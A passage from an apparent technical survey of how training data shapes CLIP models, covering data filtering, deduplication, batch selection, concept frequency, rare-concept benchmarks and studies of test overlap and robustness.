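| None | 100% | 2.5% | 17.6% | 45.9% | 72.3% |
| Language, length and size | 23% | 3.8% | 22.6% | 51.6% | – |
| Caption words | 25% | 4.6% | 25.5% | 56.1% | – |
| Image clusters | 23% | 4.3% | 26.8% | 57.2% | – |
| LAION's rule | 10% | 3.1% | 23.0% | 55.3% | 75.5% |
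| CLIP score | 30% | 5.1% | 27.3% | 57.8% | 76.4% |
| CLIP score and image clusters | 11% | 3.9% | 29.7% | 63.1% | 79.2% |

At DataComp's largest scale, a CLIP model trained for one pass over all 12.8 billion pairs reaches 72.3% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. Training on only the 3.8 billion pairs with the highest CLIP scores raises this to 76.4%. Keeping only the 1.4 billion of those that also pass the image-cluster filter, a set called DataComp-1B, raises it to 79.2%. The gain is larger one scale down, where 140 million selected pairs give 63.1%, compared with 45.9% for the full 1.28 billion. Filtering also raises average accuracy on DataComp's 38 tasks, from 62.1% to 66.3% at the largest scale and from 43.7% to 53.7% at the smaller one.

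Removing pairs at random does not help. When Gadre and colleagues trained on random subsets of 1% to 75% of the pool, larger subsets always did better. Moderate cuts made little difference because repeating the remaining pairs could make up for the missing ones, but small subsets did much worse. The gains in the table therefore come from which pairs are kept, not from repeating them.

At the smallest scale, the strictest filter does worse than the CLIP-score filter. It keeps only 1.4 million pairs and reaches 3.9%, while the CLIP-score filter keeps 3.8 million and reaches 5.1%. Apart from such exceptions, the ranking of filters at one scale predicts the ranking at another fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.90, so researchers can test most ideas at small scales, where training takes less compute.

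A filter designed to raise ImageNet accuracy can make a model worse at other tasks, such as retrieval. At the 1.28-billion scale, selecting by caption words raises ImageNet accuracy by 10 points but lowers the average retrieval score from 41.9% to 35.2%. At the largest scale, LAION's rule gives a higher retrieval score than the strictest filter (62.0% compared with 60.8%) but lowers ImageNet accuracy by almost four points.

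Filtering can also produce a better dataset than OpenAI's original without using more pairs. Gadre and colleagues found that a ViT-L/14 trained on a 400-million-pair subset of DataComp-1B outperforms OpenAI's.

### Data filtering networks

OpenAI's CLIP is a useful filter, but *Data Filtering Networks* reports that a more accurate CLIP model isn't necessarily a better one. It also reports that engineers can't keep improving the filter by repeatedly training a model on the filtered pairs and using it as the next filter. The paper's experiments used many CLIP models to filter the 128-million pool, then trained a new model on each selection. A filter's ImageNet accuracy did not predict the accuracy of the model trained on its selection. One model with ImageNet accuracy 30% below that of OpenAI's CLIP was an equally good filter.

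The quality of the filter's own training pairs mattered much more. The developers started with 10 million pairs from CC12M and gradually replaced them with raw pairs from Common Crawl, training a filter on each mixture. The filters' ImageNet accuracy fell steadily as the share of raw pairs grew. But they became much worse at filtering as soon as a small share was raw, and from then on the pairs they selected were only slightly better than unfiltered ones.

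A likely explanation is that classification and filtering use similarity differently. To classify an image, a model only has to score the right class name higher than the other names. A filter applies a single cutoff to the scores of many different image-caption pairs, so a model that has learned from mismatched captions will let similar mismatches through.

The developers also compared filters on the 128-million pool. Filtering with a classifier that separates ImageNet's pictures from ordinary web pictures gave 26.6% at best, compared with 17.6% for no filter. Filtering with a small CLIP model trained on CC12M gave 28.9%, even though that model was not tailored to a particular test.

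Their final filter is a ViT-B/32 CLIP model that builds on OpenAI's weights and 357 million verified pairs. Keeping the top-scoring 15% of DataComp's largest pool gives DFN-2B. A ViT-L/14 trained on DFN-2B for 12.8 billion samples scores 81.4%, 2.2 points more than with DataComp-1B. It also scores 1.3 points more than a much larger ViT-G/14 trained on LAION-2B with about 16 times the compute. The developers then added 30 billion web pairs to the pool and selected 5 billion from the total. A ViT-H/14 trained on those 5 billion pairs for 39 billion samples reached 83.4%, and 84.4% after further training at higher resolution. Training the filter took less than a fiftieth of the compute used to train the CLIP model.

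Verified pairs were more valuable for training the filter than for training the final model. Adding all 357 million of them to DFN-2B left the ViT-L/14's accuracy almost unchanged, at 81.3%. When the developers instead added them to pairs chosen by OpenAI's ViT-B/32, the model reached only 77.4%.

### Quality against repetition

A strict filter leaves fewer pairs, so a run of a given length repeats them more often. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) measured when strict filtering stops helping. They trained ViT-B/32 models on DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs for between 32 million and 640 million samples. At 128 million samples, LAION's rule raised average accuracy on 18 tests by 7.5 points over no filter. Beyond 450 million samples, the unfiltered pool did better. By then, the filtered run had used each of its 13 million pairs about 35 times, compared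 with only three or four times for an unfiltered run of the same length.

To predict the turning point, Goyal and colleagues start from an ordinary power law for the error $y$ after $n$ samples,

$$y = a\,n^{b} + d,$$

where $a$ is a constant, $d$ is the error that no amount of data removes, and $b$ is a negative number that describes how useful the data is. The further $b$ lies below zero, the faster the error falls. They assume that the usefulness of a pair halves after every $\tau$ repetitions, so that on pass $k+1$ the exponent is

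$$b_{k+1} = b\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau}.$$

The first pass follows the ordinary power law. Each later pass shrinks the part of the error above $d$ by a factor that depends on its own exponent. If $n_k$ counts the samples seen by the end of pass $k$, the error $y_k$ at that point satisfies

$$y_k - d = (y_{k-1} - d)\,(n_k/n_{k-1})^{b_k}.$$

They ranked the pool with a variant of the CLIP score that ignores text inside images, divided it into tenths, and fitted this formula to each of the top four. The exponent was −0.18 for the best tenth and −0.10 for the fourth-best. After four passes, the best tenth was less useful than the fourth-best had been at the start. When several groups of equal size are mixed, the exponent on the first pass is the average of theirs, and the half-life grows in proportion to the number of groups, because a larger set has many more image-caption combinations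 to compare.

Suppose a team has 10 million good pairs with an exponent of −0.18 and 10 million average ones with −0.14, both with a half-life of four passes. The mixture then has an exponent of −0.16 and a half-life of eight passes. For simplicity, let $a=1$ and $d=0$, and count samples in millions. A run of 20 million samples covers the good pairs twice, giving an error of

$$10^{-0.18}\times 2^{-0.151}\approx 0.60,$$

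while a single pass over the mixture gives $20^{-0.16}\approx 0.62$. The strict filter wins. In a run of 200 million samples, 20 passes over the good pairs bring the error down to about 0.51, but ten passes over the mixture bring it to about 0.47. The same filter that helped the short run now holds back the long one.

The fitted curves for the real pool show the same pattern. For ImageNet accuracy, the best choice is the top 10% of pairs for runs of up to 100 million samples, the top 20% for 100 to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. The best choice changes after about eight passes over the top 10% and about 14 over the top 20%.

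Those numbers come from one pool and one batch size (4,096 pairs), and Goyal and colleagues expect larger pools to allow more repetition. DataComp's results support this. Training on the pairs kept by its strictest filter takes about nine passes at every scale, but the filter loses only where it keeps as few as 1.4 million pairs. At the largest scale, ten passes over the pairs selected by LAION's rule still beat one pass over the whole pool by 3.2 points.

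### Removing near-duplicates

Websites copy pictures from one another, so a dataset can contain the same image many times even if every pair passes a quality filter. Abbas and colleagues introduced SemDeDup in 2023 to remove these near-copies. A pretrained encoder gives each image an embedding, and the method treats images with very similar embeddings as duplicates. Comparing every image with every other in a set of 440 million would take about 97 quadrillion comparisons, so SemDeDup first groups the embeddings into clusters and compares images only within each cluster. With 10,000 clusters of equal size, this cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of 10,000. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) applies SemDeDup to video with 10,000 clusters, keeps the highest-resolution copy, and discards about 30% of the data.

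*Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning* (Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2024) lists the published results on a filtered set of 440 million LAION image-text pairs. Training on the full set for 12.8 billion samples gives 64.1% on ImageNet. After SemDeDup removes near-copies, training for 8.8 billion samples gives 64.3%. Density-based pruning, a later method, also thins out the remaining clusters according to how complex their contents are, and reaches 65.5% with 5.3 billion samples. With 3.6 billion, it still matches the full set on ImageNet, but average retrieval recall on MS-COCO, counting only the top result, drops from 48.1% to 45.7%. Removing near-copies seems to save about a third of the training without lowering accuracy, while heavier pruning affects some abilities more than others.

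### Choosing batches during training

The filters described so far evaluate each pair once, before training starts. Evans and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed JEST, which selects pairs throughout training and chooses all the pairs in a batch jointly. Joint selection suits a contrastive loss because how much a model learns from a pair depends on the other captions in the batch.

JEST uses a second CLIP-style model, called the reference model, which has already learned from a small, carefully chosen dataset. The score of a batch $B$ is the loss of the model in training minus the loss of the reference model:

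$$s(B) = \ell(B\mid\theta) - \ell(B\mid\theta^{*}),$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta^{*}$ are the weights of the two models. The score is high when the new model does badly on a batch that the reference model handles well. Pairs that the new model already knows score low because both losses are small, and mismatched pairs score low because both are large.

In a typical step, JEST starts with 163,840 candidate pairs and keeps 32,768. It picks them in 16 rounds of 2,048, each time favouring pairs that would raise the score of the batch assembled so far. With this setting, a ViT-B/16 trained on 1 billion samples matched an ordinary run of 3 billion. Discarding 90% of the candidates instead of 80% reduced the samples needed to 0.67 billion. Scoring each pair separately gave much smaller gains.

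In their main comparison, Evans and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 on 4 billion samples and reached 76.9% on ImageNet. SigLIP had needed 40 billion samples to reach 76.7%. JEST used a tenth of SigLIP's samples but 23% of its compute, because JEST scores five candidates for every pair it trains on. A variant that scores smaller versions of the images used 11% of SigLIP's compute and reached 75.8%. These compute figures exclude training the reference model, which learned from hundreds of millions of curated pairs, some with captions written by another model.

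JEST therefore reduces the number of samples a model trains on, but it still needs a pool of a billion or more pairs to choose from. That pool doesn't have to be filtered first. A JEST model trained on Google's raw WebLI pairs scored 76.7%, almost the same as one trained on filtered pairs, while the score from ordinary training dropped from 73.6% to 69.4% without filtering.

As with data filtering networks, a less accurate model can be better at choosing training data. Evans and colleagues trained reference models on increasingly strict selections from WebLI. Stricter selection left fewer pairs and produced a less accurate reference model, but the model trained with its help improved more. The gain over ordinary training was 0.3 points with a reference set of about a billion pairs, 1.5 with 300 million and 2.7 with 100 million.

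### Scoring methods from 2025 and 2026

A CLIP score measures how well a caption fits its image, which only indirectly indicates how much a model can learn from the pair. *Filter Like You Test* tries to learn a pair's usefulness directly. A scoring model weights every pair in a batch, and a CLIP model takes one training step using those weights. The program then tests the updated CLIP model on labelled ImageNet training images, calculates how changing each weight would have changed the result, and adjusts the scoring model accordingly. Pairs that help with ImageNet therefore gradually receive higher weights.

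On DataComp's 128-million pool, this gives 31.6% on ImageNet, less than two points above DataComp's own best filter. The developers then used the same training procedure to combine 12 existing scores into one, which raised accuracy to 35.9%. Their largest further gain came from repeating the best pairs more often than the rest. They draw pairs at random, favoring those with higher scores, and subtract a fixed penalty from a pair's score each time they draw it. Some pairs appear as many as 56 times. The resulting set has about 26 million unique pairs and gives 40.1%, compared with 38.1% for the best earlier combination of filters on the same downloaded data. But on the 38-task average it scores 37.5%, slightly below that combination's 37.8%. A higher penalty raises the number of unique pairs to 29 million and the average to 37.8%, but lowers ImageNet accuracy to 39.5%. At the smallest scale,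 the method reaches 8.0%, compared with 6.4% for the best previous entry. The developers lacked the resources to test the two larger scales.

Ki and Chung (2026), in *INFCLIP*, show the problem with relying on CLIP scores more directly. They sorted pairs by score and trained models on successive tenths of the ranking. Pairs from the middle of the range produced better models than the highest-scoring tenth. Very high scores often belong to trivial or repetitive pairs. For instance, many web images match their captions only because the caption's words are printed in the picture.

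InfCLIP compares each training pair $i$ with a target $t$, which here stands for one ImageNet class. If $v$ and $u$ are the image and text embeddings, one of the four similar terms in its score is

$$p_{ii}\,p_{tt}\,(v_i^\top v_t)(\bar u_i^\top \bar u_t), \qquad \bar u_i = u_i - \sum_k p_{ik}u_k,$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the softmax probability that image $i$ belongs with caption $k$. The term is large when the caption fits its image (a high $p_{ii}$), the image resembles the target's, and the caption differs from the average of the captions that could also fit. A pair's final score is the one for its best-matching class. Another trained CLIP model supplies the embeddings, and scoring the 3 million pairs of CC3M takes less than a minute once they are available.

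Ki and Chung trained models with ResNet-50 image encoders on subsets of CC3M and CC12M, keeping the number of samples seen the same. The best 30–40% of CC3M gave higher accuracy than the full set, as did the best 10–20% of CC12M (1 to 2.5 million pairs). Removing the best 10% of CC3M cut ImageNet accuracy from 16.4% to 9.2%, while removing a random 10% cut it only to 15.0%.

Instead of scoring individual pairs, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, adjust how often each subject appears. They sort the images into 50,000 clusters using DINOv2, an image model trained without captions. If cluster $i$ holds $c_i$ pairs, the number drawn from it for each pass is

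$$S_i = T\,\frac{c_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j c_j^{\alpha}},$$

where $T$ is the total for the pass, set to half of the dataset. Setting $\alpha=1$ amounts to random sampling, and $\alpha=0$ gives all clusters the same number. Liang and colleagues found that 0.2 worked best. A cluster of a million pairs then contributes only four times as many samples as a cluster of a thousand, instead of a thousand times as many. Each pass draws a new selection, so the model can still see most of a large cluster over time.

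The first test used 130 million pairs that a data filtering network had selected from DataComp's pool of 1.28 billion. Training ran for 0.64 billion samples at low resolution, with a short final stage at full resolution. A fixed random half of the pairs gave 64.5% on ImageNet, drawing a new random half for each pass gave 66.2%, and also balancing the clusters gave 69.2%. On *Let It Wag!*, a test of 290 rarely pictured categories, accuracy rose from 35.5% to 46.5%. On 298 million LAION pairs with twice as much training, the gains over a fixed random half were 5.2 points on ImageNet and 10.2 on the rare categories.

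Giving small clusters more weight raises accuracy on some subjects and lowers it on others. On the DataComp pairs, accuracy rose from 50.7% to 65.2% on bird species but fell from 83.7% to 74.7% on car models. MetaCLIP's cap on common words had the same two effects.

With longer training, the model reached 72.6% using 130 million unique pairs and 299 GPU-hours. OpenAI's model with the same type of encoder scored 68.3% after roughly 10,700 GPU-hours. Cluster sampling explains only part of the difference, because low-resolution images account for much of the reduction in compute and the filtering network had already removed most of the poor pairs.

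### How much outside data a filter brings in

These results make small datasets look very capable, but most of the filters depend on models that learned from much larger ones.

| Method | Outside data used to select pairs |
|---|---|
| Language, length and size | None in the form of image-text pairs |
| Caption words | ImageNet's class names |
| CLIP score | OpenAI's 400 million pairs |
| CLIP score and image clusters | OpenAI's 400 million pairs; ImageNet's training images |
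| DFN-2B | OpenAI's 400 million pairs; 357 million verified pairs; MS-COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet |
| Filter Like You Test | OpenAI's 400 million pairs; ImageNet's labelled images; other models' scores |
| InfCLIP | A CLIP model trained at DataComp's largest scale; ImageNet |
| JEST | A reference model trained on hundreds of millions of curated pairs |

InfCLIP has the widest gap between the number of pairs it keeps and the number needed to select them. It can pick out a million good pairs only because its teacher model trained on vastly more, so someone with only CC12M could not have made that selection.

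*Data Filtering Networks* argues that filtering is not a form of distillation, since models trained on the selected pairs become more accurate than the filter. Their higher accuracy shows that they learn things from the pairs that the filter had not learned, but the choice of pairs still depends on the filter's training data.

Its developers also provide the best evidence that a good filter doesn't require OpenAI's pairs. They trained a filter from random weights on about 30 million pairs from CC3M, CC12M and Shutterstock, 15 million of them from Shutterstock. A model trained on the pairs it selected from DataComp's 1.28-billion pool scored 59.1% on ImageNet, compared with 57.8% when OpenAI's ViT-B/32 selected the pairs and 45.9% with no filter. OpenAI's model had trained on more than ten times as many pairs as the new filter. However, the filter's 30 million pairs were cleaner than raw web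 data, which matters because even a few raw pairs can spoil a filter.

Using test-related data in a filter can inflate the scores on those tests. For a ViT-B/16 trained on pairs from the largest pool, tuning the filter on ImageNet, MS-COCO and Flickr30K raised ImageNet accuracy from 72.9% to 76.2%, but the average over all 38 tasks fell from 61.2% to 60.9%. The gain extended beyond ImageNet's own photographs to its variants, where accuracy rose by 2.4 points. Still, because the overall average did not improve, ImageNet accuracy alone overstates the benefit of this kind of filter. Standard averages also barely reflect the geographic and cultural knowledge that a CLIP filter can remove.

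DataComp's filter based on caption words uses no vision model. At the 1.28-billion scale, it comes within 1.7 points of the CLIP-score filter on ImageNet but trails it by 6.3 points on the 38-task average. Matching words can find pictures of ImageNet's classes with little compute, but improving a model more broadly seems to require checking that the caption describes the image.

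## Which concepts and images the training data must contain

A CLIP model recognises some concepts much better than others, partly because those concepts appear far more often in its training pairs. Researchers have studied this dependence by counting how often each concept occurs, and by removing certain images from the training set and retraining.

### Counting 4,029 concepts

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* compares CLIP's accuracy on individual concepts with concept frequency, the number of training pairs in which a concept appears. It takes 4,029 concepts from 17 classification tests, 2 retrieval tests and 8 image-generation tests. In the classification tests, the concepts are the class names, which include fish and actions such as brushing teeth. In the other tests they are nouns, so the caption "A man is wearing a hat" supplies "man" and "hat".

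The researchers searched the captions by reducing words to their dictionary forms and indexing which captions contain each one. For a name of several words, they kept the captions that contain all of them. They searched the images with RAM++, a model that tags pictures with the concepts they show, and gave it a short description of each concept. A pair counts only if both searches find the concept, so a picture of a dog captioned "my best friend" doesn't count toward "dog".

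The team counted concepts in CC3M, CC12M, YFCC-15M (the 15 million Flickr pairs with English text) and LAION-400M, and tested ten CLIP models trained on those sets. In every set, a few concepts are very common and more than two-thirds are extremely rare, a pattern called a long tail. The same concepts tend to be rare in each set, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97, so switching to another web dataset is unlikely to fill the gaps.

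Accuracy rises along a roughly straight line when frequency is on a logarithmic scale:

$$A(f) \approx a + b\log_{10} f,$$

where $A$ is the accuracy on a concept that appears in $f$ pairs, and $b$ is the gain from ten times as many pairs. This is what the title means by "exponential": equal steps in accuracy require multiplying the data each time. The pattern held for classification and retrieval, for different prompts, and for counts based on captions alone or images alone. It also held for two variants of CLIP's training objective. In a separate test of 24 image generators the trend was weaker, and human ratings did not follow it consistently.

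The table gives average classification accuracy for four models with the same ViT-B/16 image encoder, grouped by how often a concept appears in each model's training set.

| Training set | 0 pairs | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 4.3% | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% |
| CC12M | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| YFCC-15M | 20.8% | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% |
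| LAION-400M | 51.8% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% |

With CC12M, accuracy rises from 25.6% to 57.1% over three tenfold increases in the number of pairs containing a concept, or about 10.5 points per increase. If a concept appears in 30 pairs and the model recognises it 32% of the time, then on this trend accuracy would be about 43% with 300 pairs, 53% with 3,000 and 64% with 30,000. The first gain takes 270 extra pairs, the second 2,700 and the third 27,000. Doubling the number of pairs adds about three points, whatever the starting number.

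Someone who searches for one rare bird may be able to collect 30,000 pairs showing it. To get that many from a larger web crawl with the same mix of subjects, CC12M would have to grow from 12 million pairs to 12 billion, nearly the size of DataComp's largest pool.

That calculation probably overstates how much data a concept needs, because pairs about other subjects also help. The LAION-400M model scores 52.1% on concepts that it saw in ten pairs or fewer, while the CC12M model needs between a hundred and several thousand pairs per concept to do as well. A model that has learned about many birds evidently needs fewer pictures to learn another, although the LAION model also trained for longer. Its accuracy on concepts with a count of zero is almost the same, at 51.8%. Some of those zeros are surely miscounts, since the researchers set the tagging model to avoid false matches even if it missed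 true ones.

The straight line is also an approximation. In the LAION-400M row, the three tenfold steps add 5.0, 4.2 and 9.4 points. For CC3M and CC12M, accuracy dips slightly for the most frequent concepts, those with more than 10,000 pairs. The researchers suspect that many of these are words with several meanings, such as "watch" and "bear", or broad categories that cover very different pictures.

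### A test made of rare concepts

The same team built *Let It Wag!* to test the long tail directly. It covers 290 of the rarest concepts, including Cassin's finch, the Tibetan mastiff, the Airbus A310, the letter opener and eggnog. Half of the concepts appear in fewer than 100 of LAION-400M's pairs. The team downloaded pictures from three search sites, kept only those dated after January 2023 to reduce overlap with training data, and checked the labels by hand. The test has 130,000 images, spread evenly over the concepts.

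All 40 CLIP models tested in the paper did worse on the benchmark than on ImageNet. The paper's summary puts the gap at up to 20 points, but its full results include gaps of more than 30 points for the models with a ViT-L/14 image encoder.

| Training set | ImageNet | *Let It Wag!* |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pairs | 75.5% | 45.3% |
| LAION-400M | 72.7% | 46.6% |
| LAION-2B | 75.2% | 51.0% |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs | 76.2% | 52.8% |
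| MetaCLIP, 2.5 billion pairs | 79.2% | 57.5% |
| CommonPool | 76.4% | 47.0% |
| DataComp-1B | 79.2% | 63.0% |

The choice of training data matters much more for the rare concepts than for ImageNet. DataComp-1B beats the CommonPool selection by 2.8 points on ImageNet and by 16 points on the rare concepts. The CommonPool model's ImageNet score matches that of DataComp's CLIP-score filter, so the main difference is probably DataComp-1B's extra step of keeping only images that resemble ImageNet's. Many of the 290 concepts, including eggnog and the letter opener, are ImageNet classes, which would explain why that step helps so much.

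Larger models narrow the gap between ImageNet and *Let It Wag!* scores. A ViT-H/14 trained on pairs selected by a data filtering network scores 83.4% on ImageNet and 71.9% on *Let It Wag!*. Among the high-capacity models, each extra point on ImageNet comes with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

### Does rarity cause the errors?

These results are correlations, and rare concepts may be harder for reasons other than rarity. A Cassin's finch looks much like several other finches, and an A310 much like other airliners. Such similarities could explain some of the slope and some of the gap between the two tests. Settling this would take an experiment that adds image-text pairs for chosen concepts, keeps everything else the same and trains again. The nearest evidence comes from methods that rebalance whole datasets. MetaCLIP's cap on common words raised accuracy on bird species, and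 cluster sampling by Liang and colleagues raised the score on *Let It Wag!* by 11 points. Rarity is therefore very likely part of the cause, but these experiments don't show how much it contributes.

The line must also flatten eventually, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Many S-shaped curves look straight in the middle, so the logarithmic rule is best read as describing only the range that the researchers measured.

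The researchers ran two controls of their own. Frequent concepts are also more likely to have training images that closely resemble the test images, and that resemblance could be the real cause of the higher accuracy. To test this, they removed the 50 million images most similar to ImageNet's validation set from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without near-duplicates. Accuracy fell sharply, but it still rose with the logarithm of concept frequency. The trend also appeared in a model trained on SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million artificial images and captions with a different mix of concepts. Neither control accounts for how difficult the concepts themselves are.

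In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that CLIP's accuracy on a class depends less on how often the class appears in the training data than an ordinary classifier's does. The dependence also weakens as the dataset grows. This fits the table above, where a tenfold increase in frequency corresponds to a gain of about 10.5 points with CC12M and 6.2 with LAION-400M.

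Their explanation is that CLIP chooses only among the captions in the current batch, whereas an ordinary classifier chooses among all its classes at every step, so the common ones constantly compete with the rare ones. A batch of 1,024 pairs from a set covering ImageNet's 1,000 classes contains only about 600 of those classes. When Wen and colleagues gave an ordinary classifier a random subset of classes at each step, its bias towards common classes shrank to about CLIP's level, and subsets of roughly 100 classes worked best. More descriptive captions further reduced CLIP's dependence on frequency. CLIP therefore handles unbalanced data better than older methods do, but the balance still matters.

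### New combinations of familiar objects

A model would need far more data if it had to see every combination of objects as well as every object. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP models on MS-COCO and Flickr photographs whose objects all occur in a model's training set but never all together. When searching for images from captions, the models did about as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones.

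What predicted success was the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies. For two objects it is

$$f_{\text{avg}} = \sqrt{f_1 f_2}.$$

If one object appears in 100 pairs and the other in a million, the geometric mean of their frequencies is 10,000. Doubling either frequency raises the mean by the same factor, but this takes 100 new pairs for the rare object and a million for the common one. Adding pairs for the rarest object therefore raises the mean with the least new data, and Wiedemer and colleagues recommend balancing how often objects occur.

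Their definition of a new combination is generous, however. A caption with five objects qualifies even if every two of them have appeared together before, as long as all five have not. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) describes a stricter test with generated images, each showing an ImageNet object together with something else. The measure of familiarity was pointwise mutual information,

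$$\text{PMI}(x,y) = \log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)},$$

which is zero when two words occur together as often as chance predicts and negative when they do so less often. CLIP's accuracy on the ImageNet object followed this number almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99), with a gap of 18 points between familiar and unfamiliar company. Generated pictures of odd combinations may look strange in other ways, which could account for some of the gap. Even so, the two studies together indicate that CLIP can recombine objects it knows well but still recognises them less reliably in unusual surroundings.

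### Copies of test images

Copies of the test pictures in the training data should raise scores even more than other pictures of the right concepts, but they would make the scores misleading. To check for this, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI ran a duplicate detector on 35 test datasets, adjusted its threshold by hand for each one, and split every test into images with a match in the training data and images without.

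If a share $p$ of the test images has a match, the copies inflate the total score by

$$A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{clean}} = p\,(A_{\text{overlap}} - A_{\text{clean}}),$$

where the three accuracies are for all images, those without a match and those with one. The median overlap was 2.2%, so even if the model got every copied image right and only half of the others, the typical score would be just 1.1 points too high. The measured effects were smaller. The largest was 0.6 points on Birdsnap, a test of bird species with 12.1% overlap. Country211, a test of guessing where a photograph was taken, had the most overlap (21.5%) but gained only 0.2 points. The captions of its duplicates often did not mention the place, so having seen the picture gave CLIP little help with the answer.

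OpenAI could not check how many duplicates its detector missed among 400 million pairs. The images it flagged can also be easier or harder than the rest. In one video dataset, many of the images flagged as duplicates were black frames between scenes, which made accuracy on the overlap look 20 points worse. Still, exact copies would matter much only if they were several times more common than OpenAI found.

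### Images that resemble the test

A training image can closely resemble a test image without being a copy. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2023) measured resemblance as the cosine similarity between two images' CLIP embeddings and found that it predicted accuracy well. On ImageNet-Sketch, a model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of the sketches whose closest training image had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a near-copy in the training set.

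Removing the 50, 100 or 150 million training images most similar to a test lowered accuracy much faster than removing the same number at random. But so large a cut takes out most pictures of the relevant subjects, whatever their style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore designed a narrower one, using ImageNet's own training set as the reference:

1. For each test image, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and note the similarity.
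2. Delete every LAION image that is more similar to the test image than that.
3. Add ImageNet's training images to what remains, with captions such as "a photo of a dog".

After this, no test image has a closer match in the large training set than in ImageNet. If CLIP's advantage on unusual pictures came from close matches in its training data, it should now do no better than a classifier trained on ImageNet.

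Removing 8.3 million of 201 million training images that closely resembled ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. Removing 5.7 million for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. Removing fewer than 400,000 images for each of four photographic tests changed the results very little. An ordinary classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy as the sketch-pruned model would get only about 14% of the sketches right, 30 points below CLIP. The researchers concluded that close resemblance between training and test images explains only a small part of CLIP's success, and that the scale and diversity of the data must explain more.

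They also tried the reverse and discarded the images least similar to six ImageNet-based tests. A model trained on the remaining 100 million did about as well as one trained on 200 million. The reduction would probably be smaller on unrelated tasks, because they chose the training images for their similarity to the test images.

### Training without drawings

The pruning experiment could remove a sketch of a dog from the training set but leave thousands of sketches of cats. A second study involving several of the same researchers, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), tested what happens when those sketches are missing too. The team labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions (sketches, paintings and graphics with simplified textures) or ambiguous cases. They then trained classifiers to sort all of LAION-200M and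 kept only the images classified with confidence, which left 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions.

Researchers trained ViT-B/32 models on sets of 57 million images. They measured average accuracy on photographs and on renditions, after removing renditions from the photograph tests and photographs from the rendition tests.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
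| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million photographs, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

Leaving renditions out of the training data lowers accuracy on renditions but not on photographs. On most of the rendition tests, a model trained only on photographs had about 40% of the accuracy of a model trained on a random sample. The gap was about the same at every training set size from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs did not close it. The photographs-only set also lacked ambiguous images such as collages, but replacing some photographs with renditions was enough to restore the lost accuracy.

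The model did learn something about drawings from the photographs. Models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. The best overall results came from mixtures with one to three photographs per rendition.

The two studies' results are compatible, but their conclusions differ. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues held that CLIP generalises far beyond the training images most like the test images. In 2024, Mayilvahanan and colleagues wrote that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new kinds of image, and that their result directly challenges the earlier one. They found that renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the 2023 set pruned for all six tests. A CLIP model evidently doesn't need to have seen a sketch of an object if it has seen many sketches of other things and many pictures of that object, but its trouble with handwritten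 digits also showed that it needs examples of the style.

OpenAI's overlap analysis is compatible with both studies because it covered only duplicates. A test set with no images copied from the training data can still consist entirely of familiar kinds of images.

### Language or images?

CLIP was trained on different images from earlier classifiers and also on captions, so the captions may also have made it more robust. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of the robustness: the size of the training set, its mix of images, the use of language in training, the use of language in prompts, and the contrastive loss.

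They measured effective robustness against ordinary ImageNet classifiers. If $\beta$ is the line that predicts those classifiers' accuracy on a changed test from their ImageNet accuracy, the effective robustness of a model $m$ is

$$\rho(m) = A_{\text{changed}}(m) - \beta\big(A_{\text{ImageNet}}(m)\big).$$

Most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, while OpenAI's models lose about 6.

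To separate the effect of the language from that of the images, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images. They trained a CLIP model on the images with this text and an ordinary classifier on the same images with their labels. The classifier reached 48.7% accuracy on ImageNet and the CLIP model 31.5%, but both kinds of model fell on about the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift. Neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's models. Starting CLIP training from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

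A second experiment kept the more varied images and removed most of the language. An image encoder that had learned from YFCC-15M's images alone was then trained as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose text contained exactly one ImageNet class name. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions, and its effective robustness was similar. Changing the prompts or using other contrastive methods to train on ImageNet made little or no difference to effective robustness. The size of the training set doesn't explain CLIP's robustness either, since more data only moves a model along its line, as Nguyen and colleagues also found.

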